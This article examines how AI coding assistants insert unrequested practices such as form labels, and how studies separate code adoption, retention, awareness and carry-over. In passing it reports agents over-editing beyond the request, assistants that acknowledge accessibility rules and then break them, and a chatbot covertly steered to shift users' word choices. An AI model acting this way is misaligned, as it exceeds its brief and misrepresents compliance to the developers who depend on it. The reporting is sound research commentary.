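# Silent behaviour change in AI coding tools: whether developers adopt practices they were never taught, and whether they notice

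## What does it mean for a coding tool to change a developer's habits silently?

An AI coding assistant suggests, writes or edits code for a software developer, and its output often contains more than the developer asked for. It may include labels for blind visitors when asked for a web form, or fix a bug and also add new tests, longer variable names or a particular library. If the developer keeps such an addition without noticing it, the code has changed. Over time, the developer's way of working may change too, without anyone having taught the practice or decided to adopt it. Three things are easy to confuse here: what ends up in the code, what the developer does without the tool, and what the developer knows about the change.

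Assistants take several forms. A completion tool proposes the next few lines in the code editor, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke. In a chat, the developer describes what they want and copies the answer into the project. A coding agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files, running tests and proposing changes. According to *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code, the agent can work through a problem "while you watch, redirect, or step away entirely". A developer who accepts a completion has at least had the code on screen, whereas an agent may hand over changes to a dozen files, often as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, sort the extra edits in such changes into tests, documentation, comments and formatting,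 configuration, and further program code.

### A newsletter form

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a form with which visitors can subscribe to a newsletter. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeA11y*, used a real task of this kind from an open-source website. A correct solution needed labels on the form fields, but the instructions did not mention them. A minimal answer to the request would be:

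```html
<form action="/subscribe" method="post">
  <input type="email" name="email" placeholder="Your email address">
  <button type="submit">Subscribe</button>
</form>
```

This works in a browser. The placeholder appears as a pale hint inside the field and disappears when the visitor starts typing. W3C's *Form Instructions*, part of a tutorial from the body that sets web standards, warns that a placeholder is no replacement for a label, because screen readers (programs that read a page aloud) do not treat it as one. An assistant might therefore return this instead:

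```html
<form action="/subscribe" method="post">
  <label for="email">Email address</label>
  <input type="email" id="email" name="email" placeholder="Your email address">
  <button type="submit">Subscribe</button>
</form>
```

The additions are the `label` line and the `id` on the field. W3C's *Labeling Controls* explains that the value of `for` must exactly match the value of `id`. A screen reader can then announce "Email address" when its user reaches the field, and clicking the words also selects the field. For most sighted visitors, the link does very little. Gustafson points out in *Labeled with Love* that a sighted person can usually tell which text belongs to which field, but a computer can't unless the code connects them. Ordinary text in the same place would look much the same, so a developer who checks the form by looking at it has little reason to notice what the label does.

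### Where the label came from

The developer said nothing about labels. The practice may have come from the model's training data, the maker's standing instructions or the code already in the project, and often comes from more than one of these.

A language model learns from a very large body of existing text and code to produce a plausible continuation of its input. A one-line request for a form specifies almost nothing about the form, so the model fills in the rest with what its training made likely. The same happens in design work. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* reports the company's advice that without clear instructions its model tends towards generic designs. Common practice can also be bad practice. Mowar and colleagues attribute the inaccessible code that assistants often produce to accessibility faults in the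 websites on which the models trained.

The maker's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, reach the model ahead of anything the developer types. In 2024 somebody leaked those of v0, a tool from the company Vercel that builds web applications from a conversation. The copy that Baoyu posted contains instructions to add text for screen readers and descriptions for images. It also contains an instruction to always try one particular library of ready-made components, shadcn/ui. A user who asked v0 for a form could thus receive an accessibility practice and a choice of library by the same mechanism, having asked for neither. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* prints a long prompt for a coding agent, with instructions to avoid common fonts such as Arial, to use a few meaningful animations, to make pages load properly on phones, and to add tests when the program's behaviour shifts. (Inside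 an existing website, the prompt tells the model to keep the established design.)

These instructions also change. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments by default (comments are the plain-language notes programmers leave in their code). Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the new prompt tells the model to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers people who build on its newer models a sample prompt that reverses the earlier one's instruction on tests. It tells the model to skip new tests unless the user requests them, the project requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests miss. If a developer's code suddenly has more comments or fewer tests, the cause may be an edit to a prompt that someone else wrote.

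Such prompts can fairly be called "hidden" if that means out of sight, but only some are secret. *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0*, by Simon Willison, quotes Vercel's chief technology officer recalling that the company had once been "paranoid about protecting the prompt" but had since stopped worrying. OpenAI publishes its coding prompt, while Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Publication probably makes little difference to a developer in the middle of a task, who sees the form but not the instructions behind it.

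Anthropic notes that the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives, alongside project files, saved memories and other guidance. Many teams keep a file of instructions for agents, commonly named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's command-line agent collects these files from the project's folders, lets those in deeper folders override those above them, and inserts the result before the developer's request. If a colleague wrote "label every form field" in that file a year ago, the tool is following the colleague's request when it adds a label the current developer didn't ask for. A tool can also add labels without a written rule. Mowar and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, could add proper labels by reusing patterns from elsewhere in a site.

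A practice is a repeatable way of writing or checking code, and an *unrequested practice* is one that appears in the assistant's output although the developer did not ask for it. The definition does not depend on whether the practice is useful. Goel and colleagues instead test whether an edit is needed, by removing a block from a finished change and checking whether the task's own tests then fail. The label would probably count as unneeded, since few tests check for labels, but the form is worse without it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that code may still serve what the developer intended even if the tests pass without it.

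### What can happen to the label

The developer may delete the label the assistant added, because the words "Email address" beside a field that already shows "Your email address" look like clutter to someone thinking about the design. The submitted code then does not contain the practice the assistant offered.

The developer may instead keep the suggested label without reading it, because the form looks right and the button works. This is *adoption in the code*: the practice is present in the code that the developer submits, whoever wrote it. *Retention* means that nobody has deleted or rewritten the suggested lines after a stated period, such as six months. Neither shows what the developer knows about the label, and not knowing what it does can matter later. Suppose the page gains another form, and the developer renames the field's `id` to avoid a clash but leaves the label's `for` unchanged.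 The two values no longer match, so a screen reader can't use them to connect the label to the field, although the page looks the same.

In a better case, the developer reads the extra line, wonders about it, and finds out what it is for. That involves *awareness*, meaning the developer can report, or recognise when asked, that the assistant introduced the practice. Awareness does not require understanding, since a person may remember that a label appeared and still have no idea why it matters.

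Finally, the developer may build a contact form some weeks later without the assistant and still write the label. This is *carry-over*, which means following the practice in later work done without the assistant. Only in this case has a habit changed in the ordinary sense. A tool that inserts a label every time can put labels throughout a company's websites without changing any developer's habits.

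It is tempting to read these outcomes as steps on a ladder, with each one presupposing the one before. They are not, because any of the four can occur alone:

- Adoption in the code: the developer submits the label unread, a redesign wipes out the whole form within the week, and nothing remains in the code or in anyone's memory.
- Retention: the suggestion survives the half-hour for which a log tracks it, and then the developer swaps the entire form for a ready-made one before submitting anything.
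- Awareness: the developer understands the label perfectly well, decides that the placeholder will do, deletes it and never writes one.
- Carry-over: the developer deletes the label as clutter, yet begins to type labels by hand a month later and cannot say that anything has changed.

Developers can also adopt a practice without retaining the suggested code. A developer who replaces a suggested `label` with an `aria-label`, an attribute that names the field for screen readers without showing the name on the page, has still adopted the practice of labelling fields, but a count of surviving lines would record a rejection.

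"Silently" can describe either the assistant or the developer. The assistant may offer no *disclosure*, meaning a statement of what it added beyond the request and why. Or the developer may fail to notice the change, even when an explanation appears directly above the code. Mowar and colleagues, who tested an assistant that wrote accessible code without telling users that this was its purpose, used the word to describe code improvements that most of the developers did not mention. They also asked whether adoption or awareness comes first. An assistant that supplies a practice unasked makes it possible for developers to adopt the practice before they know about it, which reverses the order usually assumed.

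### Learning while doing something else

Whether adoption turns into habit depends partly on *incidental learning*, which means learning something while trying to do something else. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, describe it as a by-product of activities such as solving a problem or seeking advice, and as common at work, where colleagues help one another with decisions. They add that people learn this way only if they engage with the information and weigh it against what they already know, and people can act on good advice without doing so.

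Programmers have always picked up much of their craft in this way. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before AI, a developer with a problem searched for answers, read explanations, weighed alternatives and then wrote a fix they could justify, learning about unfamiliar tools and trade-offs along the way. For the newsletter form, the search might have led to W3C's tutorial, which gives the reason for the label alongside the instruction to use one. Or the developer might have submitted the form's code without a label and learned of the omission in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes in. A comment such as "this field needs a label, screen readers can't name it otherwise" identifies the practice, gives the reason and leaves the developer to make the correction by hand.

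Long before language models existed, developers copied examples from websites and from each other's projects without reading them, and the copied code could include a label they never understood. But they had to find the example first, and usually passed some explanation on the way. An assistant includes the label in the code the developer asked for, so nothing separately draws attention to it. Mehra and colleagues argue that agents cut this kind of learning short and that toolmakers must deliberately design it back in. An assistant can also explain a label at any hour and as often as anyone asks, which few colleagues will do, but only if someone is curious enough to ask.

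### A few models, very many developers

Habits have spread through examples for as long as people have shared code, but the examples now come from unusually few sources. A reviewer influences a team, and a popular tutorial influences those who look it up. A handful of models supply suggestions to developers who work on unrelated projects in different countries and have never looked up the subject. When Mowar and colleagues wrote their paper, GitHub Copilot alone had more than 20 million installations in one editor's marketplace, a figure now well out of date. Changing a default in such a tool, through new training or one rewritten line in a system prompt, can alter the suggestions that all its users receive without any of them doing anything.

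This is an attractive prospect for accessibility. Most websites still have accessibility errors despite decades of standards, checking tools and campaigning, and the developers who make the errors have often had no training in the subject. An assistant can label every form field without having to persuade these developers or interest them in accessibility.

The same channel carries bad practices just as easily. An image on a web page can have alternative text, which a screen reader reads aloud in place of the picture. If that text is present but empty, the picture is marked as decorative. An assistant that left it empty for every photograph would hide the photographs from blind visitors, and automated accessibility checkers would not flag the problem because they treat the empty text as deliberate. Other additions are harmless individually but still create work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026)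 observes that when agents keep editing sound code, somebody must review each unnecessary edit and maintain it once it is merged. Some unrequested practices, such as preferring one component library over its rivals, are hard to call good or bad for any single project, but they could leave many projects dependent on the same library without anyone having compared it with another.

Awareness matters differently for helpful and harmful changes. A good label can help a blind subscriber even if the developer doesn't know why it is there, at least until someone edits the form. But a developer who never noticed the empty image text has no reason to go back and write a description.

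## What happened when an assistant wrote accessible code without saying so?

The newsletter form was one of four tasks that Mowar and colleagues gave to student developers in two experiments. In the first, they watched people work with an ordinary assistant, GitHub Copilot. In the second, they gave people CodeA11y, an assistant of their own that wrote accessible code by default, and kept its purpose to themselves. (Programmers shorten "accessibility" to "a11y", where 11 stands for the letters left out.)

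### Copilot on its own

Sixteen people took part in the first experiment. Nearly all were students, though ten had programmed in industry jobs or internships. All but one had used AI coding assistants. Fourteen did not know the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual standard for accessible websites, and the other two had no formal training in the subject.

Participants edited two real websites, those of BBC News and of the software project Kubernetes, one with Copilot and the other without any AI. The researchers told them that the study was about the usability of AI programming tools. Each task needed some attention to accessibility, but none of the instructions mentioned it:

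- Make a button more visible, which requires enough contrast between the text and its background.
- Add the newsletter form, whose fields need labels.
- Add a "Top Stories" section, whose links need text that describes where they lead.
- Improve an image for search engines, which requires alternative text.

The researchers inspected each result and rated it unacceptable, average or good. A form was good if it had both labels and keyboard navigation, and average if it had only one. For the image, a missing or uninformative description was unacceptable, and a good one needed at least three of four required details.

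Nobody asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two participants who knew the guidelines. They asked for functions and for visible changes, such as a grey background for the form. Having Copilot made no statistically significant difference to the ratings, but with eight people per task and condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. What people did with the suggestions is more useful evidence. When participants asked about images for search engines, Copilot supplied code for alternative text, with a note that the developer had to fill in the description. Participants pasted the code and submitted it with the description empty. Some deleted the `label` that Copilot had suggested.

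These people spent about 40% of their time outside the code editor, searching the web or checking the page in a browser. But looking at a page seldom reveals a missing label or image description.

### An accessibility coach called "Codally"

Mowar and colleagues concluded that developers like these would not ask for accessibility, spot accessibility faults or finish the work an assistant left for them. They built CodeA11y as an extension to Copilot's chat, with one component to address each problem. Each component is a separate set of instructions to the same language model, GPT-4o, though they call the components agents.

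The *responder agent* writes the answer using the developer's message, the hundred lines of code around the cursor and some files that describe the project. Its instructions, written as though by the developer, explain that the developer is unfamiliar with accessibility and needs code that conforms to WCAG. They also tell the model to act as an accessibility coach, link to reputable sources and point out where the developer must supply a meaningful value.

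The *correction agent* reads the error log of an automated accessibility checker and proposes fixes for any errors relevant to the conversation. The *reminder agent* reads the responder's answer and checks whether the developer still needs to do something manually, such as writing an image description or checking a colour by eye. If so, the developer gets a one-line notification in the editor.

For the second experiment, the researchers renamed CodeA11y "Codally", described it as a general-purpose chat assistant for editing websites and did not explain the pop-ups. Twenty new participants, again students and mostly unfamiliar with the guidelines, did the same four tasks. Each used Codally on one website and standard Copilot on the other.

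The experiment disguised the assistant's purpose but not its additions, since the chat answers included accessibility explanations and links, and the reminders named the steps still to do. The experiment therefore tested whether developers notice explanations they didn't ask for. If an assistant added labels without explaining them, even fewer developers might well notice.

### The scores

CodeA11y had the higher mean score in every task, on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good). The last column below was recalculated from the published means and standard deviations.

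| Task | Mean with CodeA11y | Mean with Copilot | t | Published p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form labels | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.63 | below 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Button contrast | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.78 | below 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Alternative text | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | below 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Link text | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 (printed as 1.9) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Each task had ten participants per assistant. Because every rating is 0, 1 or 2, the number of participants who received each rating can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations. With CodeA11y, seven of the ten forms were good, one was average and two were unacceptable. With Copilot, two were good, one was average and seven were unacceptable.

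For form labels, the means differ by 1.0. The standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference varies by chance, is √(0.85²/10 + 0.85²/10) = 0.38, and dividing the difference by it gives t = 2.63. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 on a scale only two points long. CodeA11y very probably helped with labels, but the interval is too wide to show whether it helped a little or a great deal.

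The other results are weaker than they look in the paper. A two-sided test checks for a difference between the assistants in either direction, and with twenty people it requires a t of at least 2.10 to reach the usual 5% level. A one-sided test checks only whether CodeA11y did better, and requires 1.73. Mowar and colleagues do not state which they used, but their p-values fit a one-sided test. For satisfaction with the two assistants, for example, they report t = 0.37 and p = 0.36, where a two-sided test would give a p of about 0.71. Only the result for form labels is significant on a two-sided test, and even that would narrowly fail a strict correction for running four tests.

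For links, the printed means give a t of about 1.4, not the printed 1.9. The published p of 0.09 matches 1.4 in a one-sided test, so the 1.9 is probably a mistake that doesn't affect the conclusion. Copilot had done well at this task anyway, with eight of its ten results rated good.

The researchers rated the websites themselves and do not report that the raters were unaware of which assistant had produced each page. They compared the complete CodeA11y with Copilot, so it is unclear how much each component contributed. The labels probably came from the responder, since a model can write a label from the form's code alone.

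### Deleted additions and closed reminders

An image description is harder, because it depends on what the picture shows and why it is on the page. CodeA11y received code, chat messages and error logs, and left the description to the developer. Six of the ten people who did the image task with CodeA11y ended with an unacceptable result, compared with nine of ten with Copilot. Mowar and colleagues report that half of the CodeA11y users wrote uninformative alternative text, the kind that only repeats the name of the field. *Early Accessibility* (2025), a paper on generating such descriptions for app icons, objects that CodeA11y's reminders leave the developer to do the slow part by hand.

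The reminders first appeared as floating pop-ups, which the editor dismissed sooner than the researchers expected, so some participants missed them. After eight participants, the researchers switched to windows that stay open until the user closes them. People read these at first but later just closed them. Average scores for image descriptions and form labels were higher with the windows, but the groups were too small for a fair comparison.

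The reminders may still have done some good. In the first experiment people had submitted empty image descriptions, but nobody using CodeA11y did. Even a useless description tells a blind visitor that there is a picture, though it is otherwise little better than an empty one.

Participants often adjusted the look of the generated code and sometimes removed the assistant's accessibility features in the process. Mowar and colleagues observe that novices check an assistant's work critically in areas they care about, such as appearance, and pass over what they know little about. That would explain why one developer keeps a label without reading it and another deletes it as clutter.

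### Four of twenty

After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether either assistant had introduced them to any new coding practices. Only four of the 20 mentioned accessibility. Mowar and colleagues were surprised, and took this as a sign that CodeA11y had improved the code "silently". Sixteen participants had no particular preference between the assistants, and average ratings for satisfaction and ease of use were close, so most people seem to have experienced CodeA11y as just another coding assistant.

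Four of 20 is 20%, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 42%. Even that range is valid only if the participants resemble a random sample of a larger group, but they were volunteers from around one university.

The question also asked only about *new* practices, so a participant who already knew about contrast had no reason to mention it. One participant who was familiar with accessibility saw the difference on the page after accepting the assistant's advice on contrast, but he said the advice had taught him nothing new, so he could truthfully have answered "no". Others may have noticed a label but not thought of it as a coding practice, or have forgotten it by the time of the interview. If the researchers had shown participants their own forms and asked about the labels, more of them might have recognised the addition. The figure of four is best read as the number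 who brought up accessibility unprompted.

Participants could also be aware of a practice without adopting it. One recalled that CodeA11y was "hinting at me to use alt texts", which Copilot had not done, but added, "But I don't think I implemented that." The same person remembered a pop-up about choosing button colours that colour-blind people can distinguish. Others said they paid no attention to such advice, or dismissed it almost without thinking, because they thought the task was about something else.

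Showing that people adopted accessible practices without awareness requires knowing how many of those who submitted accessible code failed to mention accessibility. Mowar and colleagues do not publish that number, but the scores set a minimum. Seven people submitted a good form with CodeA11y. Even if all four who mentioned accessibility were among them, at least three submitted a fully labelled form without naming accessibility as something new. The true number is probably higher and could be as high as seven. Some of these people might have submitted labels without CodeA11y, as two of the ten Copilot users did. The experiment therefore contains cases of silent adoption, but it establishes only a handful.

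The CodeA11y study did not test whether participants formed a habit, because none of them went on to build a form without an assistant. The researchers interviewed participants straight after the session and did not contact them again, so the study could not detect a practice that took hold or faded over the following weeks. They varied which assistant came first. If people who used CodeA11y first had then asked Copilot for labels on the second website, that would have been an early hint of learning, but the paper does not compare results by order. Mowar and colleagues list long-term learning and behaviour among the things they left unexplored.

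Mowar and colleagues also did not test professional web developers at work. A student with half an hour to change an unfamiliar website has good reason to accept whatever runs, and will never have to maintain the result. A professional may know the code better and have a colleague who reviews it, but professionals also work to deadlines, and many have had no accessibility training. Mowar and colleagues suggest that millions of developers could start writing more accessible code immediately if Copilot adopted CodeA11y's features. That is a reasonable extrapolation for form labels, which the assistant can add without the developer's help, but their own results count against it for image descriptions.

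### Websites that agents build from start to finish

CodeA11y relied on a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat. Coding agents can now build an entire website from a written description, and the person who asked for it may never open the code. This is called *vibe coding*. If newer models wrote accessible code anyway, a special accessibility assistant would be unnecessary. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 90 websites.

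The researchers used three agents (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen. The agents built a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. As in the CodeA11y tasks, the prompts described features and did not mention accessibility. The researchers then used automation to open each site's pages, fill in its forms and try its other functions, and ran three accessibility checkers during the process.

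All 90 websites had accessibility faults, although 80 passed every functional test. The average site had about 80 faulty elements, and every site had text with too little contrast. Labelling, the practice CodeA11y had helped with most, was still unreliable. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, some input fields or selection menus lacked a dependable name or label for a screen reader.

The agents' records suggest that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not check their work against it. Accessibility came up in 39 of the 81 runs that had readable summaries of the model's reasoning. Almost half of the agents' recorded actions were verification, but none of these checks, in any of the 90 runs, tested accessibility. Longer reasoning made no significant difference to the scores, but the choice of model did, with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scoring highest on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lowest.

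Huq and colleagues then did something close to what CodeA11y's designers had done. They edited two popular accessibility *Skills*, files of instructions that an agent can load when they are relevant to a task, so that the agent would load them without the user asking. One covered accessibility in general, and the other contained scripts for checking contrast. The agents rebuilt 24 of the websites with each Skill.

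Each site's score was 100 minus the average of two percentages: the share of page elements with a fault and the share of checkable WCAG criteria that the site violated. A site with dozens of faults can therefore score near 90. The general Skill raised the mean score from 88.1 to 92.1 and the contrast Skill raised it to 92.6, but no site became fully accessible. The share of elements with poor contrast fell from 12.5% to 4.0% with the contrast Skill and to 4.6% with the general one.

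With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and five got worse. A change in any single site means little, because scores typically differed by several points when Huq and colleagues repeated some of the original runs with identical settings. Still, some of the new faults followed a recognisable pattern. Agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden names that no longer contained the words on the screen. These names may help someone with a screen reader, but they cause trouble for someone who operates the page by speaking the visible words. Instructions to write accessible code can therefore make some aspects of it less accessible, which is a good reason to prefer two-sided tests for a tool like CodeA11y.

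The general Skill also broke some of the websites' functions. The average pass rate on functional tests fell from 97% to 78% with the general Skill, and was 94% with the contrast Skill. Mowar and colleagues compared their assistants on accessibility, satisfaction and ease of use, but published no equivalent figure for whether the code worked. If accessibility instructions sometimes break a feature, a developer will notice the broken feature long before the better label, and may reject both changes.

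Three blind testers tried six of the websites. They reported fewer problems with the version built using the general Skill than with the original in five of nine comparisons, the same number in three and more in one. Their reports did not follow the automated counts closely. The checkers found 25 faulty elements in the original travel journal, where each tester reported two or three problems. They found only 15 in the original meal planner, where the testers reported between five and ten.

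Accessibility instructions also helped in tests by Intopia (2026), an accessibility consultancy, which reports that every model in its latest round improved when given the firm's own Skill, though it tested only simple page components. But Steenhout (2026), in *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?*, describes assistants that acknowledged detailed accessibility rules, explained why they mattered and then broke them, sometimes through eight or nine rounds of correction. This is one person's experience, and Steenhout is an accessibility specialist who openly opposes generative AI, but it suggests that developers should check the code even when an assistant promises it will be accessible.

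A model that falls short of the standard could still write better pages than many people do. AIMAC, a public leaderboard of AI models' accessibility, asked models to build pages in 28 categories. Their business pages averaged 10.7 faults by AIMAC's count, compared with 44.8 for the home pages of real businesses. But different checkers produced the two figures, and a new demonstration page has none of the advertising and accumulated code of a working website.

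These tests of current agents provide newer evidence of what assistants produce by default. They did not involve developers deciding whether to keep a label or reporting afterwards what the agent had added, so the finding about awareness still rests on CodeA11y's 20 participants.

### A worse year for home pages

The latest scan of popular home pages does not show the improvement one might hope for if assistants were quietly spreading accessible code. Every February, the American group WebAIM checks the home pages of the million most popular websites for accessibility errors that software can detect. Ott's *this still not for everyone* shows that the share of pages with at least one error had fallen each year since 2020. In 2026 it rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The average number of errors per page also rose, from 51 to 56.1, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*.

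News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026) reports that 83.9% of home pages had low-contrast text, up from 79.1% in WebAIM (2025), and 51% had form fields without labels, up from 48.2%. The share of pages with missing alternative text fell from 55.5% to 53.1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that more images have useful descriptions, because a scan for missing text counts a meaningless description as present.

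WebAIM considers AI-assisted coding a likely contributor to the rise, along with heavier use of ready-made frameworks and libraries. Pages have also become larger and more complex. The scan can't separate these causes because it records what is on a page, not who or what wrote it. The increase is also less dramatic over two years, since it roughly returns the web to its 2024 level, when 95.9% of pages failed and the average was 56.8 errors.

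One change in the scan does resemble what Huq and colleagues saw in their agents. The use of ARIA, a set of attributes that describe parts of a page to screen readers, grew by 27% in a year. Pages with ARIA averaged 59 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that the attributes did not necessarily cause the errors, since pages that use them are also more complex. The News Wire article suggests that AI tools may be adding many accessibility attributes, often wrongly, so that a page can pass an automated scan and still not work properly for a blind visitor.

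## How can a study tell use, habit and awareness apart?

A label in a finished form shows only adoption in the code. Researchers need other measurements to find out whether the developer has formed a habit of adding labels or knows the label is there, and the usual measurements are easy to overinterpret.

### Scoring and comparing code

The most direct method is to inspect what developers submit, as Mowar and colleagues did. To get their top rating, the button needed enough contrast in every state, including when the pointer rests on it. Such a score shows whether a practice is present and how well it was carried out, but not where it came from, because a developer who has labelled forms for ten years gets the same score as one who has just pasted in the label.

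A second method compares the programmer's final code with the AI's suggestion. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then gave them an AI-generated solution and let them revise their own. They compared the two both line by line and by structure, using a plagiarism detector. For each comparison, they calculated how much of the programmer's code matched the AI's and how much of the AI's code the programmer had used.

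These percentages measure copying well, but they are a poor guide to whether a developer adopted a particular practice. The assistant's version of the newsletter form has five lines. If the developer deletes the label and submits the other four, the whole submission matches the suggestion and 80% of the suggestion is used, but the label was the practice of interest. Neither comparison counts comments, so a developer could copy the assistant's whole commenting style without changing the result. The unaided first attempt is the most useful part of the design, because any resemblance between that attempt and the suggestion cannot come from the suggestion.

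### The authorship problem

When people write code with AI, a change in their code may come from the model rather than from them. If a developer's pull requests contain twice as many tests after the team adopts a coding agent, the developer may have started writing more tests, or the agent may have written all the extra ones.

Linguists face the same difficulty. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) illustrates it with "delve", a word that ChatGPT used unusually often. When the word appears in an article, a reader can't tell from the text whether ChatGPT produced it and the writer left it in, or the writer picked it up from ChatGPT and now uses it unprompted.

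Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the word "delve" in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste it. They transcribed hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes and kept those that sounded spontaneous. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted from trends in other words. Its use later fell below the predicted level. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as an AI word. That possibility is a good reason to measure awareness separately from use.

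They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The synonyms were assigned at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, and participants were choosing the words themselves because it was no longer there. The experiment covered only a few minutes, so it shows that word choices carry over but not that they become a lasting habit.

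The programming equivalent is a new task with the assistant switched off. The task has to start from an empty project, since a developer who can open last month's form will copy its label along with the rest. Researchers must also block other access to AI, as Mowar and colleagues did in their first experiment by turning off the search engine's AI-generated answers. Even then, people who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual, so a label in such a test shows that the developer can write one unprompted, but not that they normally do.

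When the assistant stays on, researchers can use telemetry, the automatic logging of what a developer does in the editor, to help separate the developer's typing from the assistant's text. For *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) built a logger that recorded eight kinds of event, including insertions, deletions, copying, pasting and switching to another window. It ran alongside Amazon's assistant but did not record the assistant's suggestions directly, so the researchers inferred them from text that grew by more than three characters at once. They treated a paste after a switch of window as material from outside. Such rules can misclassify text, and logs can have gaps. Some participants had no recorded activity, and the researchers could not tell whether they had ignored the assistant or the logger had failed.

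Even a perfect log would show only who typed the code. A developer can copy a label from the chat window by hand, so typing is good evidence of a habit only if no suggestion was visible. Developers who use coding agents type very little code, so their requests become more informative. Someone who starts asking every agent for labelled fields has changed a habit, even if they no longer type the labels themselves.

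### Before and after, with a comparison group

Public repositories, where projects keep their code, hold years of work by many thousands of developers, while experiments are short and small. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of pull requests written by coding agents, includes reviewers' comments and their decisions on each change. Researchers can see whether a change added tests and what reviewers said about them, but not what the person who submitted it had read or understood.

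Comparing a team's code before and after it adopts an agent is misleading, because much else changes too. The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a group without the tool from the change in the group that got it. Suppose the share of pull requests with tests rises from 30% to 45% among developers who adopt an agent, and from 32% to 42% among similar developers who don't. The estimated effect is (45 − 30) − (42 − 32) = 5 percentage points, rather than the 15 from the first group alone. Awan (2026) used this method on 669 developers and found that code reviews had become quicker and less detailed both among developers whose projects had agents and among those whose projects had none.

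The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the agent, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a check of this kind, using monthly activity in four projects over the six months before they adopted an agent. Activity was mostly flat, which is mildly reassuring, though these four projects were not the ones in the paper's main comparison.

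The comparison group must also work without the tool. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates projects that show no trace of earlier AI use from those that had already used AI-assisted editors, because the second group's "before" period may already contain AI-written code. But an accepted completion can look exactly like typed text, so developers in the comparison group may use AI without leaving a trace. If they do, their habits may shift too, and the calculation will probably understate the effect.

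Difference-in-differences addresses whether the tool caused the change, but not whether the developer or the agent did the work. A well-matched comparison can establish that agents brought more tests into a project without showing that any developer writes more of them.

### Asking developers who wrote it

Researchers can use surveys to reach many people and ask about motives, which logs don't record. But surveys are much less reliable for establishing who produced what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, then asked them a week later who had supplied each idea and sentence. When people had done both steps alone, they correctly identified the source of the idea about 92% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had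 written the sentence, they were right only 38% of the time, and most of the time they remembered the chatbot's idea as their own.

The test used general writing, and nobody seems to have repeated it with code. But a developer who accepts a suggested label and rewrites its wording is in much the same position, and may later sincerely say that they have always written labels. A study that asks developers who wrote something therefore also needs a log to check their answers.

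### Testing awareness

Psychologists have argued for decades about *implicit learning*, which means learning something without being aware of it. In a typical experiment, people's behaviour changes, but they give no useful answer when asked what they learned. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed this research and concluded that most of it had not shown unconscious learning, because the tests of awareness were poor. They proposed two criteria for a good test.

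Under their *information criterion*, a test must cover the information that drove the behaviour. In experiments from the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People produced more plurals but could not report the rule. Dulany showed in 1961 that they had been following a different rule, which was to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also plural. These people knew what rule they were following, but the experimenters had asked them about the plural rule instead.

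A study of form labels can easily repeat this mistake. A developer may keep writing labels because clicking a label selects its field, which is handy when testing a form. This developer would have nothing to report if asked about accessibility, but could still explain the habit. Researchers should therefore ask about the line of code and its visible effects as well as its official purpose.

Their *sensitivity criterion* requires the awareness test to detect conscious knowledge at least as well as the behavioural test does. A developer building a form can see the editor, the page and a half-written field, all of which can help them remember. None of these is present in an interview an hour later. If the label appears in the code but the developer doesn't mention it in the interview, the interview may just have been the less sensitive test.

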